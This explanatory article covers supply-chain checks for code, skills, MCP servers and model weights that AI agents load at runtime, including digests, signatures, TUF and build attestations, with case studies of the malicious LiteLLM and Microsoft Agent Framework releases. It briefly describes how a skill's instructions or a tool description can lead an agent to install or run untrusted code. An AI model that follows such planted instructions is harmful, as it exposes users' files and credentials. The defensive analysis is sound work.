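# Provenance attestation for the code and models that AI agents load at runtime

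## What an agent loads while it works, and what can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works inside a program called a harness. The harness gives the model a task, then runs the commands it proposes and returns the results until the task is done. The agent often needs something its computer lacks, such as a code library, a tool, a set of instructions or another model, and it can usually fetch these from the internet by itself. Whatever it fetches and runs tends to have the same access as the agent, which may include the user's files and passwords.

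A supply-chain attack tampers with software on its way from author to user. Engineers developed checks against such attacks well before agents began installing software, and provenance attestation is one of them. A file's provenance is the record of where it came from and how it was built. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable claim about a file. A provenance attestation lets the receiving computer check a file's origin without a person's involvement. The files and bundles that an agent loads, which are what these checks examine, are called artifacts.

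### What arrives in the middle of a task

The simplest example is a package, a bundle of code that a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, distributes by name. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that repair a broken software environment in a loop of acting, observing the result and adjusting, which includes installing missing packages. Installing a package takes one line, and if that line gives no version, the registry supplies the newest release at that moment, as Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) note of npm in *YUL*. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, point out that Python's standard install command can run code from the package during installation, before the agent uses the package.

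Agents often get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to find and call outside programs. A program that offers tools this way, called an MCP server, lists each tool with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model reads the description as trusted context. Some servers run on the user's own machine, so their code must be installed there. According to the protocol's documentation, the MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, stores metadata rather than code, and the metadata points to packages on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub. Starting a server from the registry therefore involves looking up its package and then downloading it.

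A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). Of these, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were pure text. The model uses the instruction file to decide when to use the skill and how to build the command that starts it, and the harness then runs that command with the user's privileges. Even a skill with no code can cause code to run, because the model may carry out an install command it reads in the instructions.

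Agents also download weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, from hubs such as Hugging Face. For example, an agent might fetch a speech model to transcribe a recording. Weights can be fingerprinted and signed like any other file. They also count as artifacts under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a supply-chain security specification that defines an artifact as any immutable blob of data.

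Remote tools are the exception because the agent sends a request to someone else's server and gets back a result without loading the tool's code.

### What ordinary deployment has that an agent lacks

In ordinary deployment, a developer picks a library, tries it out and saves a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses, usually with a fingerprint of each. The production server then installs the listed versions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that conventional software settles its dependencies before deployment, while an agent assembles them as it runs. In their example, an agent booking a trip to Berlin searches for hotels, finds a blog that promises a corporate discount, and downloads the Python library that the blog suggests. Whoever deployed the agent had no chance to vet that library and may never have heard of it.

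Ordinary practice is somewhat less careful than this contrast suggests. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, a common format for scientific code, did not document their external dependencies. Bagmar and Saraf cite research in which installing the average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, more than most developers will ever look into. People also introduce vulnerable dependencies, though somewhat less often than agents do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared dependencies that agents and humans introduced in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Of the agents' 37,574 dependencies, 2.5% had a known vulnerability at the time, against 1.6% of the humans' 40,110. But somebody still has to accept a pull request, whereas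 a package that an agent installs for its own use runs immediately.

When an agent installs a package, the pause and the record that come with human installation disappear. Bagmar and Saraf argue that human installation has survived its lack of checks because developers may notice a misspelled name or a strange web address before pressing enter. Of the four harnesses they tested, one asks the user to approve each command, and the other three ran commands without asking under the settings in the test. None automatically checked a package's name, source or version. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call.

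Controls on what an agent may do can't replace checks on what it loads. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, separate an agent's identity and permissions from the question "what is it made of, and has that changed?" A company can identify an agent correctly and authorise and log its every action, even though a compromised version of one of the agent's dependencies replaced the original the day before.

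The record matters as much as the pause, because each check below compares the arriving file with a record that the agent's side already holds. An agent that has just found a package usually has no such record, unlike a developer with a lock file.

### One file and five checks

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of contracts in PDF format, and the machine has no program that turns PDF into text. The agent searches, settles on a converter with the invented name pdf-heron, and downloads version 2.4.1. The genuine file has the fingerprint 7c1e…a94f, also invented and much shortened. Before anything runs, the harness could make these comparisons:

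| Check | Question | Comparison for the converter |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Are these the same bytes? | The downloaded file's fingerprint with the recorded 7c1e…a94f |
| Signature | Whose key signed this? | The signature on the release with the public key on file for pdf-heron |
| Signed metadata | Which files are current? | The version and digest on offer with the repository's signed, dated list |
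| Build attestation | Which source and which builder? | The repository and build platform in the attestation with the ones the agent's side expects |
| Reproducible build | Does the source yield this file? | The fingerprint of an independent rebuild with 7c1e…a94f |

It makes sense for the harness to do this checking rather than leave it to the model's judgement. Sharma and colleagues describe how to do this with a hook, a fixed command that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. The hook does the same thing every time, even if the web page that recommended the converter was persuasive.

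**Digests.** A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function, written H, computes from a file's bytes. Any change to the bytes changes the digest, and for a sound function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The harness accepts the file if

H(file) = recorded digest

If a compromised server sends an altered converter, H(file) produces a different digest, such as 03bd…51e8, and the harness refuses the file. A pin is an exact version or digest that a later download must match.

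The protection this rule gives depends on where the recorded digest came from. If the agent copies the digest from the page that also serves the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both, and the comparison will catch little beyond accidental damage. Storing the digest and the file separately helps. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires a SHA-256 digest in the registry entry for one kind of server bundle, while the bundle itself is hosted on GitHub or GitLab. The client, not the registry, checks the bundle against the digest before installation. This check stops an attacker who can replace the bundle on GitHub but cannot edit the registry entry, though not one who controls both. The MCP page's example entries for npm and PyPI packages give only a name and a version number, so npm or PyPI determines which bytes arrive.

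What the pin covers also matters. Docker, which publishes a catalogue of MCP servers, ties each local server to one Git commit, which identifies an exact state of the source code. This fixes the source Docker builds from, but a user who wants to be sure of the finished image also needs the image's own digest.

**Signatures.** Nobody can record the digest of a release that doesn't exist yet, so a pin has to change with every update. A signature avoids this. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. With the private key they compute a signature over a message, here the digest 7c1e…a94f together with the name and version, and anyone who has the public key can test it:

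Verify(key, message, signature) = true

The harness must then compute H(file) and compare it with the digest in the message, because the signature check alone does not show that the message describes the file on disk. A valid signature means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. It does not identify that person, and signatures made with a stolen key also pass.

An attacker can supply all three of the rule's inputs. If the agent fetches the public key from the same place as the converter, an attacker can put a false converter there with a false key and a matching signature, and Verify will return true. The agent's side must know beforehand that the key belongs to pdf-heron, or be able to authenticate it with another key it already trusts. The key or identity that a client trusts before it has checked anything else is its root of trust.

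**Signed metadata.** A file's signature still verifies after the file is out of date. Suppose version 2.3.0 of the converter had a security hole that 2.4.1 fixed. Version 2.3.0 still carries its genuine signature, so anyone able to answer the agent's request can serve it and pass the signature check. The remedy is a signed list of the current files and their digests, with an expiry date. Here the list names 2.4.1 with digest 7c1e…a94f, so 2.3.0 does not match, and if an attacker replays last month's list, the harness can detect that it has expired. TUF (The Update Framework) works this way, and its specification requires clients to ship with trusted root keys for every repository they use. An agent has no such keys for a repository that nobody configured.

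**Build attestations.** The digest, the signature and the list of current files don't show how the file was made. If malware on the publisher's laptop adds code to the converter just before signing, all three checks will still pass. With a build attestation, the build platform (a hosted service that turns source code into the finished file) signs a record instead of the publisher. The record states that the file with digest 7c1e…a94f came from a particular source repository and build process. Under SLSA's guidance, the harness verifies the signature against a list of builders it already trusts (a fixed key or, with the signing service Sigstore, an identity), confirms that the digest in the record matches the file, and compares the remaining values with the source repository, builder and parameters it requires for this package.

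The expectations matter because anyone can copy an open-source repository, change the copy and build it on the same reputable platform. The resulting attestation will be valid and will correctly name the copy as its source. Only a harness that already knows which repository pdf-heron belongs to can detect the substitution. SLSA allows a verifier to accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later one differs, but this doesn't protect a first download, and most downloads are first downloads when an agent is working on a new problem.

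**Reproducible builds.** An attestation is only as trustworthy as the platform that signs it. If a build is reproducible, others can test the platform's work by repeating the build from the same source and checking that they get a bit-for-bit identical file. Two independent rebuilds of pdf-heron that both give the hash 7c1e…a94f are good evidence that nobody tampered with the build. The rebuilders must be independent because, as SLSA warns, one flaw in shared pipeline software could compromise them all. Some builds can't easily be made reproducible. An agent with the source and the exact build environment could do the rebuild itself, but in the middle of a task it is more realistic to look up the results of rebuilders it already trusts, which again requires a list that somebody drew up earlier.

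### Three questions to keep apart

A user with an unfamiliar converter on their machine has three different worries: whether it is the file the publisher released, whether the publisher made it as claimed, and whether it is safe to run.

Digests, signatures and signed metadata help check what was released, and build attestations and reproducible builds help check how it was made, but none of the five directly shows that it is safe. A malicious publisher of pdf-heron could put harmful code in the public repository, build it on a hosted platform, sign it properly and let anybody reproduce it. The converter would then pass every check in the table while sending the contracts to a stranger. SLSA explicitly does not cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, or whether developers followed secure coding practices. Provenance can still help indirectly by identifying the source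 where investigators can look for the harmful code.

A skill can come from an honest publisher and match its digest exactly, yet still have a security flaw in its dependencies or its own scripts. Among the ClawHub skills whose dependencies Li and colleagues could resolve, 49.6% relied on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability, and in 78.3% of those cases the vulnerability was already public when the skill was released. These percentages may overstate the harm, because input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. The team also tested 22 flaws in skill authors' own scripts in a sandbox and found that 21 were exploitable from end to end.

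Bagmar and Saraf instead require a secure installation to be authentic (from a trusted index), intended (the package the developer actually needs) and safe (free of known, unpatched vulnerabilities). Their "safe" is narrower than "safe to run", which also rules out malicious publishers and undiscovered flaws. All five checks assume that the package is the intended one, because pins, keys and expectations are filed under a package's name, and the agent supplies that name. If the agent asks for pdf-herron with a double r, and somebody has published a package under that name, the harness can verify the release and the build without error and still install the wrong program.

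## LiteLLM in March 2026 and the limits of pinning by digest

An agent can request a package by its correct name and still receive malware if attackers are able to publish under that name. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. Within minutes, ordinary installs were fetching the malicious versions.

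### From a security scanner to PyPI

The attackers got in through Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had used access left over from an earlier break-in to put credential-stealing code into Trivy's official releases, which came to light on 19 March (Microsoft, 2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its own build pipeline and believes this was the origin of the attack (*Security Update*, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states more definitely that the compromised Trivy dependency exposed an API token, a secret that authorises uploads to the registry.

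The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They didn't change the source code in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which had no release matching either version. Both versions collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a server that the attackers controlled. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

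Accounts differ on how long the two versions stayed available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and repeats the figure in its *security townhall updates* (2026). *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more credible, because a FutureSearch engineer could still download the malicious file at 11:58. Counted from the first upload, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) estimates about 13:38.

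The dispute affects the download counts. FutureSearch's total of 46,996 covers only its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted over 119,000 for the whole period. Both totals measure downloads rather than victims. One automated build system can download the same package many times, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server.

PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users had no pin. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. If 119,000 of those fetched the malicious versions, about 46% of installs were taking the newest release. PyPI gives a range of 40–50%. The estimate assumes average traffic that morning, but even a sizeable error would leave a large share of users without a pin.

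### How the malware reached an agent's tool

An engineer at FutureSearch found the malware because it crashed a laptop. The company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that an MCP plugin inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of something else the plugin installed.

The details come from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a transcript of the engineer's investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At 10:58 Cursor started a local MCP server with uvx, a command that downloads a Python program and its dependencies, then runs it. The server depended on LiteLLM, and uvx fetched version 1.82.8, which had been published six minutes earlier. A bug in the malware made each Python process start another. About 11,000 processes accumulated, and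 the engineer forced the machine to shut down at 11:09.

Much of this reconstruction relies on Claude Code's reading of the laptop's logs, and Claude Code at first wrongly concluded that the suspicious processes were not malware and had probably come from Claude Code itself. The chain of infection has better support. Cursor's log recorded the download, the malicious file was in uvx's cache, and a fresh copy that the engineer downloaded into an isolated container contained the same file. FutureSearch also described the route in its own words in the first disclosure. The evidence supports the report, which makes this an unusually clear documented case of an agent's tool fetching malware.

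When Cursor reconnected to a server that somebody had set up earlier, the start command resolved the server's dependencies from scratch and downloaded the malicious package. No model picked LiteLLM or proposed an install command. Asking the user to approve the agent's commands would probably not have helped, because the download happened before the agent called any tool. The engineer triggered the malicious package again by reopening Cursor later that day.

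The same laptop also held a software project that used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and accepted only versions below 1.77.3. That project was unaffected.

### Floating versions and lock files

The server and the project differed in how they stated their requirements. A floating requirement accepts a range of versions, for example "LiteLLM 1.80 or later". The installer looks up the available versions in the registry and downloads the newest one that fits. Whoever can publish the next version therefore decides what every client with a floating requirement receives. The LiteLLM attackers only had to give their version a higher number than 1.82.6, the last genuine release.

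FutureSearch looked up the requirements of all 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM:

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum only, such as 1.80 or later | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum, but above 1.82, such as below 2.0 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum that excludes 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

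So 88% of these packages would have allowed the malware to be installed. The real exposure was wider, because it included packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly, which FutureSearch did not trace.

With a lock file, the installer no longer makes this choice for direct or indirect dependencies. According to PyPI, a proper lock file must contain a digest of each package, so the output of the common command `pip freeze` doesn't qualify because it lists only names and versions. Without the digest, a client can't detect whether the file for a given version has changed.

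The LiteLLM attackers added new versions without altering old ones, so a client that had pinned 1.82.6 by version number was as safe as one that had pinned it by digest.

A more important limit for agents' tools is that lock files protect the developer who keeps them but not the people who install what that developer publishes. Suppose an MCP server's developer keeps a lock file in the source repository, but the published package requires "LiteLLM 1.0 or later". The developer's own builds will use the locked version, but anyone who starts the server with a command like uvx will get the newest LiteLLM, as happened on the FutureSearch laptop.

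### Three clients on the morning of the attack

Consider three clients that each install LiteLLM at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, when 1.82.8 is eight minutes old.

The first wrote its lock file before the attack. The file names version 1.82.6 with the digest 164a3ef3e19f309e…, which is the start of the real SHA-256 value that LiteLLM later published for that release. The installer requests 1.82.6, computes

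H(file) = 164a3ef3e19f309e…

and accepts it. The newer versions never come into consideration. This client is safe for as long as nobody refreshes the lock file while the malicious versions are available.

The second client has no pin, so it requests the newest version and gets 1.82.8, and the malware runs. If the client rebuilds its environment the next day, after PyPI has removed the malicious versions, it will get a clean copy, but the passwords the malware stole will still work until somebody changes them.

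The third client also has no pin at 11:00, but it is trying to be careful and makes one. Its tool picks the newest version, downloads it, computes the digest, and writes both into a new lock file. Call the digest of the malicious file m. From then on the client accepts a file only if

H(file) = m

and the malicious file passes this test every time. If a colleague installs from the same lock file at noon, the digest matches and the colleague's machine runs the malware too. The client would even refuse a clean copy, because its digest would differ from m. Once PyPI removes the file, new downloads fail, which limits the damage. But a copy left in a local cache would still match, which is why FutureSearch told affected users to delete their caches as well as the package.

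The third client cannot easily detect its mistake, because everything about the file is consistent. According to Claude Code's inspection, the malicious package included a manifest that listed the added startup file with a SHA-256 digest.

It isn't clear how many clients ended up in this position. Sourcegraph's *detecting supply chain attacks at scale with deep search* describes a search of the company's indexed repositories that found no exact pins to the two malicious versions. This is weak evidence because the search only matched the name and version written together in one form, and some lock files put them on separate lines. It also would have missed any lock file that an agent wrote in a temporary folder and then deleted.

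An agent that installs a package for a new task is usually like the second client or the third. Telling it to pin everything by digest only turns the second into the third, which helps little on the first download. It also needs evidence from outside the file. LiteLLM had published such evidence by 27 March, when it listed digests for 20 earlier PyPI releases after comparing each release with its source code, but this was three days too late for anyone who installed during the attack.

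A client could have detected the missing GitHub release at the time, but only if it was set up to expect one from LiteLLM. PyPI supports a more systematic check through Trusted Publishers, in which a project's build workflow uploads releases with short-lived tokens and PyPI can show an attestation of where each release came from. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack, so a missing attestation would not have looked odd on 24 March. A malicious release can also have a valid attestation, as happened with TanStack's JavaScript libraries.

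### Tags that attackers can move

A digest protects much better than a version number against an attacker who can change which code the version number refers to. GitHub Actions runs a project's builds and tests, and it can load ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. A build file usually refers to an action by a tag such as "v4". In Git, which stores the code's history, a tag is a label attached to one commit, and anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move it to another. GitHub Actions looks up the tag on each run and executes the commit it currently points to.

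In March 2025, attackers moved the release tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a code change touches, to a malicious commit. Attackers did the same to Trivy's actions in March 2026. Projects that never changed the version in their build file could still receive the malicious code, because the tag they used now pointed to it. In the LiteLLM attack, by contrast, a client that stayed on its old version was safe.

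A project can defend against a moved tag by pinning the commit itself. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents and history, so the identifier works as a digest. A project that had pinned an earlier, clean commit would have kept running that commit wherever the tag pointed. PyPI recommends pinning commits in release workflows. LiteLLM now advises users to fetch the public key for its Docker images from a fixed commit, because fetching it by tag depends on the repository's tag protection.

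A commit pin covers only the action's own code. Microsoft reports that the attackers compromised Trivy's scanner program as well as two of its actions. If a pinned action downloads the newest scanner when it runs, the client is still using an unpinned scanner. The same applies to a pinned MCP server or skill that installs other packages when it starts.

According to Snyk, the attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a poisoned Trivy action. If LiteLLM's pipeline loaded that action through a moved tag, pinning the action to a commit in one build file could have protected the credentials and kept the malicious versions off PyPI. The users who installed LiteLLM on 24 March could not add that pin to the project's build.

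### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period protects clients that have no earlier record. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, say three days, and picks the newest of the rest. On 24 March, both unpinned clients would have skipped 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and installed a release published by 21 March. The third client would then have recorded the digest of a file from before the attack.

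Waiting before installing new releases works when others discover the malware before the waiting period ends. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours, and Telnyx, another Python package compromised in the same campaign, after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A three-day wait would have been ample for both, but it would not stop malicious code that stays hidden for weeks.

PyPI calls the practice a dependency cooldown and suggests setting it for the whole machine. The installer uv already supported this in March 2026, and PyPI expected pip, Python's standard installer, to accept a setting such as "three days" from April. A machine-wide setting suits agents well because it applies to every install without the model having to specify it. However, a user can switch the wait off for a single command, and presumably so can an agent that is free to write its own commands, so the harness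 has to enforce the wait if it is meant to bind the agent.

Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, since they are new releases too. If a publisher fixes a dangerous flaw on Monday, a client with a three-day wait stays vulnerable until Thursday, while the fix draws attackers' attention to the flaw. PyPI therefore advises combining the wait with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, skip the wait by default for security updates. This exception is safe only if the evidence that an update fixes a flaw comes from outside the release, since attackers could describe their own release as an urgent fix.

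An agent working in a temporary environment may have no such service. Its harness could check whether the older version has a known flaw and, if so, allow the newer one or ask a person. A permanent pin has the same drawback with no time limit, because the client misses every later fix until somebody updates the pin. Attackers can also try to keep clients on old versions through rollback and freeze attacks, which TUF addresses.

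### Microsoft Agent Framework in November 2026

Eight months after the LiteLLM attack, attackers published malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit made specifically for building AI agents and workflows that combine several of them. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and neither was available by 21:30 (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*). Both versions ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework, and stole credentials, especially those for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build systems.

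Nobody has publicly established how the attackers gained publishing access. Read found signs that they built 1.26.1 outside the normal release process and uploaded it directly. The repository had no tag for that version, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Genuine releases include a ready-to-install package and a source archive, and are published together with a core package of the same version number. Version 1.26.1 had no source archive and relied on core version 1.26.0. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise durabletask, another Microsoft package, but Read found no link between the two incidents.

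By 22 November Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker gained access, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The news site The Register had suggested that someone misused a GitHub administrator account, but nobody else has confirmed this. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that Microsoft advised rebuilding affected environments and replacing any credentials that might have leaked.

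The analysis of the three clients applies here whatever the cause. A client that had already pinned 1.26.0 was safe. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a requirement such as "1.26 or later" let the malware in. A client that made its first pin at 20:40 would have recorded the malicious file as correct. A lock file's entry for the core package would have looked normal because the malicious versions used the genuine core. Applications built on the framework kept working.

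The damage was probably far smaller than in March. Read puts normal traffic at about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 180 in 45 minutes. The attackers also sent the stolen data to a free web service that, according to Read, captured at most 50 transmissions, though each could contain working credentials.

The attack continued after the first malicious version was removed. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that by 21:13 version 1.26.1 was gone from PyPI and 1.26.2 was the latest release. A user who saw the first warning and reinstalled the newest version then would have got the malware again.

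A waiting period gives security companies that examine new releases as they appear time to find at least some malware without waiting for it to harm someone. In November, Endor Labs detected both malicious versions within three minutes of publication. The objection that nobody will discover the malware if everybody waits has some support from March, when the first report came from a user whose laptop had crashed, and only because the malware had a bug.

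## The Update Framework and tools found mid-task

A client that has never installed LiteLLM has no digest to compare with the download. The Update Framework (TUF) can supply one in its signed lists of current files, so the client needs only the right keys for the repository. TUF is a specification with software libraries, and programs such as pip do the installing. The specification was at version 1.0.36 in October 2026, according to the references of *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries.

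### Why TUF uses several keys

Work on TUF began in late 2009, building on the updater for the anonymity software Tor. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) explain the design in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. Update systems of the time usually relied on a single signing key or a web server's certificate, so a thief with one key could send malware to every client. In August 2008 an attacker broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora Linux. Fedora then distributed a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which may have been stolen. Around the same time, an attacker got a Red Hat system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key safe, but it had no secure way to make clients reject the signed packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get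 any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

The Update Framework defines a key's risk as the probability of its compromise multiplied by the damage that would result. A key that signs something every day has to be kept on a connected server, where theft is more likely, so its theft should do little harm. A key that can replace all the others should be kept offline and rarely used.

### Roles, thresholds and delegation

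In TUF, a role is a set of keys with one job and a threshold, which is the number of different keys that must sign before a client accepts the role's file. If the threshold is two out of three, a thief with one key can do nothing. Four roles are compulsory:

| Role | Contents of its file | Where its keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Offline |
| Targets | The path, length and digests of each available file | Offline |
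| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Ideally offline, often online |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the snapshot file | Online |

An optional fifth role signs a list of mirrors, servers that hold copies of the repository. Each of the four files in the table has its own version number and expiry date. Samuel and colleagues recommend that the timestamp file expire quickly and that the root file last a long time, even several years, because signing it often would expose the root keys. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), the plan for TUF on PyPI, proposes that the timestamp and snapshot files expire after one day and the root and top-level targets files after one year.

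The targets role can delegate part of its job. For example, it might let the developers of pdf-heron, the invented PDF converter, sign only for paths that begin with "pdf-heron/". The client checks that every delegation in the chain covers the requested path. If two delegations cover the same path, the earlier one takes priority. The role that granted a delegation can withdraw it by signing a new file without it.

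Delegation can produce large metadata files in large registries. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI with a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries, and the snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB. Kuppusamy and colleagues instead sort about 2.3 million files into 16,384 bins by a hash of their names, so a client downloads the list for one bin rather than for all of PyPI.

### The client's checks in order

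The Update Framework's specification sets out a fixed sequence, slightly simplified here:

1. The client notes the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update.
2. It loads the newest root file it already trusts, say version N, and asks for N+1. It accepts N+1 only if enough of the root keys in version N and enough of those in version N+1 have signed it. It repeats this until it finds no newer version, then checks that the last one has not expired.
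3. It downloads the timestamp file, checks the signatures, compares the version numbers with its stored copy and checks the expiry date.
4. It downloads the snapshot file, which must match the version and digest in the timestamp file. After checking the signatures, it confirms that no targets file has a lower version than in its stored snapshot or has vanished from the list. It then checks the expiry date.
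5. It downloads the targets file, checks it against the snapshot file, and checks the signatures and expiry date. If the file it wants is not listed there, it searches the delegations in order.
6. It downloads the wanted file up to the declared length, computes H(file) and compares the result with the digest in the targets file.

The client saves each metadata file to permanent storage after accepting it. The installer gets the package only after step 6. Because step 2 goes through every root version in turn, a client that has been switched off for years can still catch up with the current keys.

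### The attacks and what stops them

The specification names ten attacks, which The Update Framework's *Security* page describes in more detail:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | Sends any file they like | Signature thresholds and the digest in the targets file |
| Rollback | Sends older files than the client has seen | Stored version numbers, which may not go down |
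| Fast-forward | Inflates version numbers so that later genuine files look like rollbacks | Deleting the stored timestamp and snapshot files when their keys change |
| Indefinite freeze | Keeps sending the same files to hide an update | Expiry dates |
| Mix-and-match | Combines metadata from different moments | The version numbers in the snapshot file |
| Endless data | Sends a download that never ends | Declared lengths, and a fixed limit where the client does not yet know the length |
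| Extraneous dependencies | Makes the client install unrelated software as well | Dependency lists that a signature or digest covers |
| Wrong software | Sends a genuine file that the client did not ask for | The digest listed under the requested path |
| Malicious mirrors | Uses one mirror to block updates | Trying other mirrors with the same checks |
| Key compromise | Steals fewer keys than the threshold | Thresholds, separate roles and replacement of keys through a new root file |

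"Stops" means that the attack fails, though the client may still not get its update. Anyone who controls the client's connection can cut it off, and TUF only ensures that the client notices.

The entry for extraneous dependencies is partly an inference, because the specification assigns no single field to that attack. A targets file can list dependencies in a free-form field, and packages usually contain their own list. A mirror cannot add to either list without breaking a signature or a digest, but a publisher can still list a harmful dependency.

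The harm from stolen keys depends on which ones are stolen. According to Samuel and colleagues, a thief with only the timestamp key can hide updates until one of the other files expires. With the snapshot key as well, the thief can mount mix-and-match attacks. To send malware, the thief also needs enough targets keys, or else enough root keys. A repository that loses a threshold of its root keys can recover only by sending clients a new root file through some other trusted channel.

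### A rollback and a mix-and-match attack in numbers

Take again the security hole in pdf-heron 2.3.0 that version 2.4.1 fixed. A client has already seen the list with the fix, and an attacker on the network replays an older set of files:

| File | Stored by the client | Sent by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Version 310 | Version 295 |
| Snapshot | Version 84 | Version 80 |
| Targets | Version 41, newest converter 2.4.1 | Version 39, newest converter 2.3.0 |

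All the old signatures are genuine. Suppose also that none of the files has expired. The client still stops at step 3, because 295 is lower than 310.

If the attacker has also stolen the timestamp key, they can sign a new timestamp file, version 311, that points to snapshot 80. Version 311 is high enough, but the client also compares snapshot versions and rejects 80 because it has already seen 84. If the attacker has the snapshot key as well, they can sign a snapshot 85 that lists targets version 39. The client rejects this at step 4 because 39 is lower than 41.

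The version numbers here are those of the metadata rather than the converter. PyPI keeps old releases available, so its current list would contain both 2.3.0 and 2.4.1. A client could still deliberately choose the older release, for example because of a pin or a waiting period.

To illustrate the mix-and-match attack, suppose the converter uses a font library, here called glyphkit, and each project signs its own delegated targets file. The client's stored snapshot 84 lists version 12 of the converter's file and version 7 of glyphkit's. The glyphkit developers then fix a vulnerability, and snapshot 85 lists versions 13 and 8. The attacker lets through snapshot 85 and the converter's version 13, but sends glyphkit's old version 7. The client rejects that file because snapshot 85 requires version 8. It could not have detected the attack from its own stored copy of glyphkit's file, which is also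 version 7.

### A known registry and a source found mid-task

TUF suits an agent that uses one known registry. If the harness comes with the registry's root file, the client can get an authenticated digest for pdf-heron the first time the agent asks for it, before running anything. Nobody needs to have recorded the converter's digest beforehand, because the root keys cover the whole registry. Getting the digest this way is better than making a first pin from the download, and it defeats an attacker who controls a mirror or the network.

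The Update Framework (TUF) probably would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. Under *PEP 458*, developers upload packages as before and PyPI signs the metadata automatically. The attackers had a valid upload token, so PyPI would have listed version 1.82.8 with a correct digest, and every check would have passed. In the public discussion of *PEP 458*, a member of Python's security response team said they knew of no case in which somebody had corrupted PyPI's stored data in a way that TUF would detect, whereas people uploaded malicious packages every day that were "legitimate" according to the metadata. A follow-up proposal, *PEP 480*, would let developers sign their own releases with keys that PyPI does not hold. That would have helped LiteLLM only if the attackers had been unable to steal or use the signing key too. TUF's threat model never covered this kind of attack, because Samuel and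 colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure.

If a web search leads the agent to a site that runs its own repository, the client has no trusted root keys for that repository. TUF provides no way to secure "arbitrary installation of new software", which its specification lists as a non-goal. If the agent downloads the root file from the site itself, an attacker's files can also pass all six steps, just as they can pass a signature check when the key comes from the same place as the file.

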